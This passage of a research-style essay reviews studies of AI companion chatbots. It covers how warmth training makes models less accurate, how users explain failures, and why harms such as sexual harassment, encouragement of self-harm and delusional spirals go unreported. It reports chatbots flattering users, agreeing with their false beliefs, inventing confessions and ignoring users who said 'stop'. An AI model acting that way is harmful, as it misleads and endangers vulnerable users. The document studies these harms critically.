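People may trust a companion because it is kind, but a kinder chatbot can be less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the tone warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on these replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

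The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and warm training raised these by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The rise was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree.

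Two checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and these versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not simply become less capable. Only instructing a model to be warm, as a companion's persona instructions may do, had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be.

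These results are discouraging for the bereaved woman. If she writes that her father would have lived had she called the doctor an hour earlier, she is expressing sadness and perhaps also a false belief. A warm model is particularly likely to agree with her then, and she is particularly likely to take its agreement as sympathy from someone who knows her.

Sadness had this effect, but when users' messages expressed closeness to the chatbot, the gap was about the same as for a plain question. All five models date from 2024, and a developer could train a newer one to be both warm and accurate. The results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warm companion may send its user more false messages. But the study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether the user would be better or worse at catching them.

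### Seeing a mind without taking its advice

If attributing a mind to a chatbot made people gullible, those who thought it was conscious should follow its advice more readily. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 American adults. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. They also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 of its mental capacities.

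People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice considerably more often. Those who thought it more capable of experiences such as happiness or fear followed its advice slightly less often, and there was strong evidence against a positive link between believing it conscious and taking its advice. Frequent users of social apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but followed its advice less.

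However, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general. A survey of attached users could therefore find high trust even if they were fairly cautious about acting on what a companion told them.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how well people distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. The answers labelled as ChatGPT's came from earlier participants and were wrong more than a third of the time. Based on the change in people's accuracy after the advice, they accepted about 60% of the correct answers that conflicted with their own and about 57% of the incorrect ones, a sensitivity close to zero. This estimate concerns errors on questions where many people were guessing, not deception, but it shows that people can be selective about whose advice they take without being able to tell whether the advice is good.

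Two other experiments count against a simple link between a humanlike manner and trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia et al., 2026) varied how warm and how competent a chatbot was. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6. Of the two, only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found that behaviours such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond made people like and trust chatbots less.

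But the people in *CompanionSim* read transcripts of conversations they had no part in, most of them simulated. Endearments can be off-putting to an onlooker but might have the opposite effect on the person they are meant for. Kadambi and colleagues' participants did chat with the bot themselves, but about biology, history, lifestyle or relationship advice, and the version they were talking to changed every two messages.

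Questions about population are also a poor model of what attached users ask. Believing that a chatbot has feelings might well give them a reason to trust it about love or grief, but not about geography. Colombatto and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that people in close relationships with chatbots struggle to see when they should be sceptical, but concede that there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism affects susceptibility.

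### False accusations

Users who attribute a mind to a chatbot can also accuse it of lying. After Dr. Kerry corrected Drew, one of Sen and Lee's participants decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie. The participant was right to suspect deliberate deception, but the researchers had planned it, not Drew. The man in Erdal's study who received dead links made a similar accusation, although he had invited made-up answers.

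A user's suspicion of infidelity could also prompt her AI companion to make up an affair. Suppose she asks where he was last night. He wasn't anywhere, but given a romantic persona and a jealous question, the model is fairly likely to produce a story about another woman. If she then asks outright whether he cheated, the model may say yes, as it may to any leading question. Between people, a confession would usually settle the matter, but this one is also made up, and her suspicion has led her to believe something false that she would otherwise never have heard.

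An accusation that a companion has stopped caring, like the one the woman with Alaric made, is harder to classify. She may be wrong about his feelings but right that the messages have changed, so a researcher would have to decide which claim to score before counting the accusation as a false alarm.

False alarms can do more harm than starting a quarrel. A user who distrusts her companion after a harmless mistake may also ignore its sound advice to see a doctor. Disappointment might push an attached user from trusting too much to doubting everything, as happened on a small scale when Drew's earlier friendliness came to look like a trick. None of these studies counted false accusations among companion users, so it is unclear how often this happens.

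### An experiment that would connect the two

None of these experiments measures both how a person explains a chatbot's failures and how well that person can distinguish its deceptive messages from its honest ones. The claim that human explanations make attached users easier to deceive therefore combines results from different people in different situations.

A direct test could begin with a lapse in an ongoing conversation. Researchers would randomly give users either a technical explanation ("the program found no note about this") or a human one ("he was distracted"), and check which explanation each user accepted. All users would then judge a series of further messages, some honest and some deceptive. If the technical explanation only lowered the criterion, users would have become more suspicious of all messages, including honest ones. If it raised sensitivity, they would have become better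 at telling which messages to doubt.

The researchers would need messages whose truth they could check. They could not check "I missed you", but they could use "I read your story again last night" if the system's logs showed that it had not, or praise that the same model also gave to a much worse story. The harder problem is ethical, because studying attached users would require sending deceptive messages in the voice of a companion someone loves, and explaining the deception afterwards could damage the relationship. Using a stranger's companion would avoid that harm but remove the bond that the experiment was meant to study.

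## What these explanations do to the reporting of harm

Suppose the bereaved woman writes to her AI companion that she wishes she could be with her father. It replies that this sounds peaceful and that her father must be waiting for her. A stranger would see a reply that missed a possible sign of suicidal thoughts and may have encouraged them. But she may think it is the kindest thing anyone has said to her since the funeral, and so see no reason to report it.

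A harm report is an account of harm given to someone who can act on it, such as the company, an app store, a regulator or a court. A complaint to the AI companion itself doesn't count. A forum post is a borderline case because it reaches the company only if someone who works there reads it.

### Five steps to a report

Before reporting harm, a user has to notice the event, see it as harm, hold someone else responsible, know where to report it, and decide that reporting is worth the trouble. The woman stops at the second step, as does a user who takes a cruel reply as a joke. A user who thinks she provoked the reply stops at the third, because she blames herself.

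Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur, users notice 80% of them, and each later step halves the number left. These percentages are invented, and they result in 50 reports. Each of the other columns changes the percentage at one step.

| | Basic case | Only a quarter seen as harm | Everyone knows a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Seen as harm | 400 | 200 | 400 |
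| Someone held accountable | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Channel known | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Report judged worth its cost | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The chatbot is equally harmful in all three columns. A regulator who saw only the bottom row might conclude that harm had halved in the second case and doubled in the third.

Reports can also misrepresent which harms are common. Suppose 500 of the events are unwanted sexual advances and 500 are cold, dismissive replies, and users see half the advances as harm but only a tenth of the cold replies. With the other steps as in the basic case, 25 reports will be about advances and 5 about cold replies.

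In practice, the steps toward reporting harm affect one another. Someone who is angry enough will look for a way to report, and someone who knows that a report button exists may be more likely to see a reply as reportable.

### Where each explanation interferes

Researchers have observed many of the explanations and the responses that go with them. But none of the studies described here followed users from explaining a failure to deciding whether to report it, so the last column of this table is all inference.

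| Explanation | Step most affected | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He's in a mood" | Seeing harm | Users speak of a companion's "post-update blues" | They wait for the mood to pass instead of reporting |
| "It's my fault" | Holding someone accountable | Users feel guilty and reword their messages | They look for a better prompt and report less |
| "The company is interfering" | Holding someone accountable | Users blame the company and protest against its filters | Filters attract complaints that harmful replies do not |
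| "He needs me" | Judging the cost | Users feel unable to delete a companion | They fear that a report will change or remove him |
| "It's a software fault" | Seeing harm, knowing a channel | Users vote against bad replies | They find the button sooner but may report a glitch, not a harm |

The best evidence on moods and self-blame comes from Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues' *Too human and not human enough* (2022). They analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 users wrote in a Replika forum between June 2017 and April 2021. One user had assumed that even their Replika hated them, then learned from the forum that an update had changed other people's companions too. Until then, the user had been hurt but had nobody to complain about except the Replika.

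Another user felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being so negative around it, and couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. The user was partly right about the cause, since the model did tend to mirror what people wrote. But the company had chosen to release a chatbot that would tell a depressed person it was depressed too, and a user who thinks of herself as a bad parent will probably not consider the company's decision.

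Users can also disagree about whether the same kind of event is harmful. Some posted screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide or self-harm and found them funny. Others were dismayed, including one who had been about to self-harm, had no "real people" to talk to, and found that Replika's answers made things worse.

Laestadius and colleagues found a pattern they call emotional dependence, in which someone continues a relationship despite its harms and puts the other party's needs first. One user felt guilty for not talking to Replika enough and imagined her waiting by her phone. Another user told a Replika about plans to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

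A user who feels this way might well hesitate to report her companion, because a report could seem like informing on him. Nobody has documented a user who withheld a report for this reason, but the fear would have some basis. Complaints about Replika's sexual behaviour peaked in December 2022, and two months later the company restricted erotic role-play for everyone. The complaints may have had little to do with the restriction, since the Italian regulator's order and press coverage came in between. Still, a user who remembers losing a partner that February could reasonably conclude that other people's complaints had ended her relationship.

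Privacy concerns also discourage reporting. In interviews with long-term users, Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant* found that many trusted the companion with secrets but distrusted the company that stored them. To report a reply, a user may have to draw the company's attention to the conversation she least wants its staff to read.

*I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, found a similar worry in 111 posts and 4,401 comments collected from a Replika forum in May 2024. Some users had become hesitant to discuss intimate topics with their companion because they worried that new rules or laws might one day count against them. The same worry could easily also deter them from reporting harm.

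Users in the 111 posts also did much of the work of managing harmful replies themselves. They advised one another to write "STOP", to vote against a bad reply, or to replace "grab" with "touch" in role-play because the chatbot might treat "grab" as violent. Such advice can work, and users whose companion behaves better after they change their wording have less reason to complain.

Blaming the company should lead to more reports, since it takes the user past the third step. But many of the complaints Henriksen and colleagues found were about restrictions. Users called themselves "test bunnies" and suspected that Luka, Replika's owner, meant the safety of its business when it spoke of safety. They urged one another to "vote with their wallets" by moving to less restricted apps. Those who campaigned for GPT-4o were likewise angry about a company's decision to change a model.

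Many of these users supported a ban on sexual images of minors, and the people writing "STOP" evidently wanted a limit that worked. The users seem to have objected mainly to limits that only the company controlled. A company that just counts complaints could therefore conclude that its customers want fewer safeguards, when some of them want safeguards they control themselves.

Users who explain an AI failure in technical terms may not report it either. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom did not believe that AI could care about them. They still disclosed more sensitive information than they otherwise would have, because the chatbot was helpful and seemed to understand them. People can risk their privacy without mistaking the software for a friend, and they may be no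 more aware than anyone else that there is something to report.

People who have no bond with a chatbot may also not report its failures. *When chatbots fail* drew on 23 interviews about customer-service chatbots and found that people felt anger, frustration and even betrayal. They coped by seeking support, trying to solve the problem, accepting it or withdrawing. Accepting the problem and withdrawing produce no report, so researchers would need to compare attached users with ordinary customers before attributing attached users' silence to attachment.

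Sometimes a user holds the chatbot accountable but not the company that provides it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) ends with a message from a participant who had been harmed by long conversations with a chatbot. The participant wrote that the chatbot was "just an AI" and, if it had lied, might not have known it was lying. The participant still blamed the chatbot but forgave it, writing that a true friend wouldn't turn away after one fight.

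### Sexual harassment in Replika reviews

Sexual harassment is a useful test case because many people already have a word for it and know that it is wrong. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika on Google Play, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They excluded very short and very long reviews, then kept the 35,105 that a program classified as negative. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. Two people checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

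In 177 of the 800 reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 106 it sent or requested unwanted photos, and in 79 the behaviour began very early, sometimes within minutes. Another 317 reviews had too little detail to classify. A review could count in several categories.

Many of these users had tried to stop the advances within the app before they posted a public review. In 85 reviews, they described safeguards that had failed, including downvoting a reply, saying "stop" and choosing a relationship setting. One user had chosen the "brother" option specifically to avoid advances and received them anyway.

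Reviewers blamed several parties:

- In 93 reviews, the user described the behaviour as a sales tactic. The chatbot would start a sexual conversation or send a blurred picture, and the app would then offer a subscription.
- In 21, the user criticised the company more generally, for example for having advertised sex and then denied it.
- Some condemned the chatbot in moral terms, as a "prostitute" or a predator.
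- One suspected that other people's conversations had taught it to behave like this.
- Some believed that employees were typing the messages.

Between 93 and 114 reviews (12% to 14% of the total) fall into a category that places responsibility directly on the company. The count is a range because the first two groups can overlap. The true share is probably higher, since a reviewer who ends with "fix it please" also assumes that a developer is responsible.

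The users who complained of a sales tactic had good grounds, because someone built the feature that shows a blurred picture and then a payment screen, whatever made the model flirt. The belief in hidden employees is almost certainly wrong, but users who hold it get through the early steps of reporting quickly, because an adult targeting children is an obvious thing to report. A false explanation can therefore still lead to a report, though perhaps not a very effective one, since the company can truthfully deny the accusation without addressing what its chatbot wrote.

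This is doubtful evidence about attached users. Someone who receives a sexual message in the first five minutes has no relationship to protect and can uninstall the app. A few reviewers had more to lose. In 20 reviews, users compared the app unfavourably with its earlier versions, and one of them had relied on Replika as a listener when there was nobody else. Such a user might explain an unwanted advance as a phase her companion is going through. This explanation would be hard to find in this study because she would have no reason to write a negative review.

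The monthly share of reviews containing these complaints never exceeded 2.97%. The peak in December 2022 coincided with a new feature that let male avatars send erotic selfies, and complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual content. This suggests that researchers can use reviews to detect a change in a product, even though they can't tell from them how many people it affected.

### Harms with no obvious name

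Other harms are harder to describe to an outsider. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, collected 35,390 screenshots of conversations that 10,149 users had posted in a Replika forum up to March 2023. Two researchers sorted 2,000 of them by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. About 29% of the screenshots contained behaviour they classed as harmful.

| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Includes |
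|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated attacks |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Factual errors, false claims about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice |
| Self-inflicted harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug abuse, self-harm or suicide |
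| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims to have watched or recorded someone |

The second category is closest to what attached users complain about. In one example, a user mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time for work. In the case that gave the study its title, a Replika said it had slept with someone else and that it had been "worth it". A friend would understand at once why this hurt, but a regulator would ask which rule the company had broken, and no rule prohibits a chatbot from saying it was unfaithful.

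Zhang and colleagues also sort cases by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. When the chatbot starts the behaviour, it is a "perpetrator" if it carries out the harm itself, for example with an insult, and an "instigator" if it encourages the user to do something harmful. When the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a "facilitator" if it joins in or helps, and an "enabler" if it approves or fails to object.

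They intend these roles to help assign legal responsibility. They suggest that a company might be directly liable for what its system did if the system was a perpetrator, and liable for missing safeguards if it was a facilitator or enabler. The roles may also predict which users blame themselves, though nobody has tested this. In the invented exchange about her father, the woman raised the subject and the companion agreed, which makes him an enabler. She could easily think that he had only gone along with her, and the harm comes largely from something he didn't say.

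In one screenshot, a user used the app's feedback system to vote against one of Replika's replies during a role-play, and Replika answered with abuse. It is unknown whether the vote influenced that answer, but someone who saw it as revenge might hesitate to vote again.

### Recognition after the event

Some people recognize the harm only after it is over. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using general-purpose chatbots intensively. They had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or grand theories. Several came to believe that the system was alive, and some became romantically attached to it.

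At the time, participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families. They later spoke of a "break", after which they saw things differently, according to *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster on the same project (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026). One said, "I was just wrong", and the poster also includes the word "Stupid". If these remarks are typical, recognising the harm can lead straight to self-blame, so the user passes the second step but stops at the third.

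One participant had asked the chatbot that had helped to cause the episode to help analyse what had happened. Another planned to keep using chatbots because they were so useful for work. Yang and colleagues recruited their participants from an online community for people who had been through such episodes, so everyone they interviewed had already recognised that something had gone wrong. People who still believed in the theory or the relationship would not have joined the community.

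Relatives may notice harm earlier than the user does. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote 90. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, though it applied to only a fifth of cases.

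Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 47 of those the person believed the AI was conscious. They recorded a loss of insight, meaning the person couldn't recognise their own beliefs as mistaken, in about 60% of the reports by others but only 22% of the first-hand ones. The figures for social isolation were about 84% and 31%.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people without insight may be less able to recognise or report what is happening to them. They also acknowledge that relatives may write mainly about the worst cases. The form probably also contributed, since it included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had isolated themselves. Four of the reports described a death by suicide, so only someone else could have written them.

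A user's explanation therefore matters less if someone close to her explains the failure differently. The woman's sister might read the message about their father and see at once what was wrong with it. But attached users often keep these conversations private, and an isolated user may have nobody who would ask to see them.

The project's history suggests that the lack of a channel had also kept people from reporting harm. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told WAER (2026) that he had looked for help after witnessing such a case and found very little. He then searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the writers to fill in a Google form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and received around ten responses, six of which described deaths or hospital admissions. These people had thought the events serious enough to post about, but had lacked anyone to collect their accounts.

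A detailed report can be useful even if the user has misunderstood the cause. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 589 distinct conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. When current chatbots continued these conversations, they still showed many of the same behaviours. The test needed only the saved conversations, so it did not matter whether the original users had blamed the model, the company or themselves.

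### Why the samples give no rate

None of these studies has the figures needed to calculate what share of a known group of users was harmed, or what share of those harmed then told someone able to act.

Complaints of sexual harassment make up 2.3% of the negative app reviews in the sample collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, and 0.5% of all the reviews they started with. Among the screenshots that Zhang and colleagues collected about the same app, over a largely overlapping period, 4.7% show sexual misconduct. The figures differ because people choose what to put in a review and what to show a forum, and none of them is a percentage of users.

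Each study also has gaps. Namvarpour and colleagues probably lost some of the fullest accounts by excluding long reviews, and their check caught the language model's false positives but not the complaints it had missed. The screenshots overrepresent whatever users found shocking or funny enough to share. Laestadius and colleagues searched for words connected with mental health, so their count of 218 posts describing negative experiences and 144 describing positive ones doesn't mean that Replika harmed more people than it helped. Henriksen and colleagues stopped reading when new posts added no more themes, so they can't say how common each harm is.

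The more basic problem is that everyone in these samples had told someone. People who stop at one of the first three steps are missing from every sample, apart from a few whose relatives wrote instead. If human explanations do suppress reports, this evidence can't include the users who kept quiet because of them.

### Where a report can go in late 2026

A user who gets as far as looking for a reporting channel will find several, which differ in what she has to recognise and how much she has to prove.

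| Channel | What she has to recognise | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or report in the app | One reply was bad | The reply itself |
| App store | The app breaks the store's rules | Usually a description or screenshot |
| US Federal Trade Commission | The company misled or unfairly treated consumers | Nothing in order to complain, though the agency needs evidence to act |
| Lawsuit under California's SB 243 | The operator broke a duty in that law | The breach, an injury, and a link between them |
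| Other lawsuit by a user or family | The product or the company's carelessness did serious damage | The damage and its cause |
| State attorney general | A business practice is harming residents | Nothing in order to complain, since the state has to prove its case |
| EU product liability law | The product was defective | The defect, the damage, and a link between them, with some help from presumptions |

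The in-app vote takes the least effort, but a user may think she is telling her companion what she dislikes rather than reporting harm to a company. The failures that reviewers described also give her little reason to expect her vote to have any effect.

App stores have power over companion apps. In a post that Henriksen and colleagues quote, Luka justified its ban on nudity by pointing out that Apple and Google had just removed a competitor, Chai. Users noticed that Replika was less restricted on the web, where the stores' rules don't apply. A complaint to a store can therefore lead to a rule for everyone, which some users will avoid by using the web version.

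Anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law but doesn't settle individual cases. Three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, have complained to it about Replika, accusing the company of deceptive marketing and of exploiting users' emotional dependence. An attached user might call the same dependence love, and would be unlikely to make that complaint herself.

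California's SB 243 (2025) was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), it attracted attention because it lets injured individuals sue. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*).

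But the injury has to result from a breach of the law, which imposes only narrow duties. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and have a protocol for suicidal thoughts. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must also remind minors to take a break after every three hours of continuous use, and must take reasonable measures to protect them from sexually explicit content. None of these duties covers an adult whose companion ignores the word "stop" or turns cold after an update. The companion's reply about the woman's father might fall under the suicide protocol, but she would first have to think of it as an injury.

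In September 2026 California went further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a boy who died by suicide in 2025. Operators must now either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the new laws penalise companies for harm to children. The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

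If a company chooses to treat all users as minors, attached adults will find that their companions have changed again. They will probably see this as more interference and complain, so a law passed after reports of harm could lead to many complaints about safety measures.

Families have brought some of the best-known lawsuits over harm from chatbots, including one against Character.AI after the death of a 14-year-old boy. They have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and the user's conversations with it are usually central evidence. A parent who reads those conversations afterwards has no bond with the companion and no reason to excuse it.

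State attorneys general can sue without an injured user bringing the case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Namvarpour and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, that courts may sometimes presume a defect, and that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. This could cover a diagnosed anxiety disorder but probably not a week of feeling miserable. They also place some hope in a proposed AI Liability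 Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn.

To use any of these channels, the user must describe the event as something a company did or failed to prevent, but she doesn't need to understand context windows or model updates. None of them can handle the complaint "he stopped loving me," but they might be able to handle "the company advertised a companion who cares, and it told me to kill myself."

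### Proposals for better reporting

Most proposals concern the app. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest a safeword that reliably ends an unwanted conversation, a traffic-light signal for how comfortable the user feels, and limits that the chatbot remembers. Zhang and colleagues want users to be able to rate replies for harm and human moderators to review serious cases. Neither team tested its proposals. A safeword could spare the user further harm without the company learning that anything had happened, so it might reduce reports unless the app recorded its use.

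The Human Line Project's form is the closest thing to a trial of a new reporting channel, and people responded to it quickly. But Brisson approached people who had already told their stories in public, and there was no comparison group. Reminders that a companion is an AI are a poor substitute for a reporting channel because they don't include information about where to report a harmful reply.

Companies could measure reporting much better than outside researchers can, because they hold the conversations. Reviewers could take a random sample, count the harmful replies, and check how many led to a report. They could then compare cases in which the user blamed herself, the companion or the company to see whether these explanations affect reporting. Reading the conversations raises privacy concerns, and users who already distrust the company would have reason to object.

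From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes reports that include protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts but no personal information about users. Such reports can show what a company says it does in a crisis, but not how many users were harmed and did not report it.

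A simpler change to address users' fear of losing the companion would be a notice next to the report button saying that a report will not delete the companion. Researchers could test whether more people then report harmful replies. But the company could not honestly promise that the companion will stay the same, because the fix for a harmful reply may be a filter or an update that changes everyone's companion.
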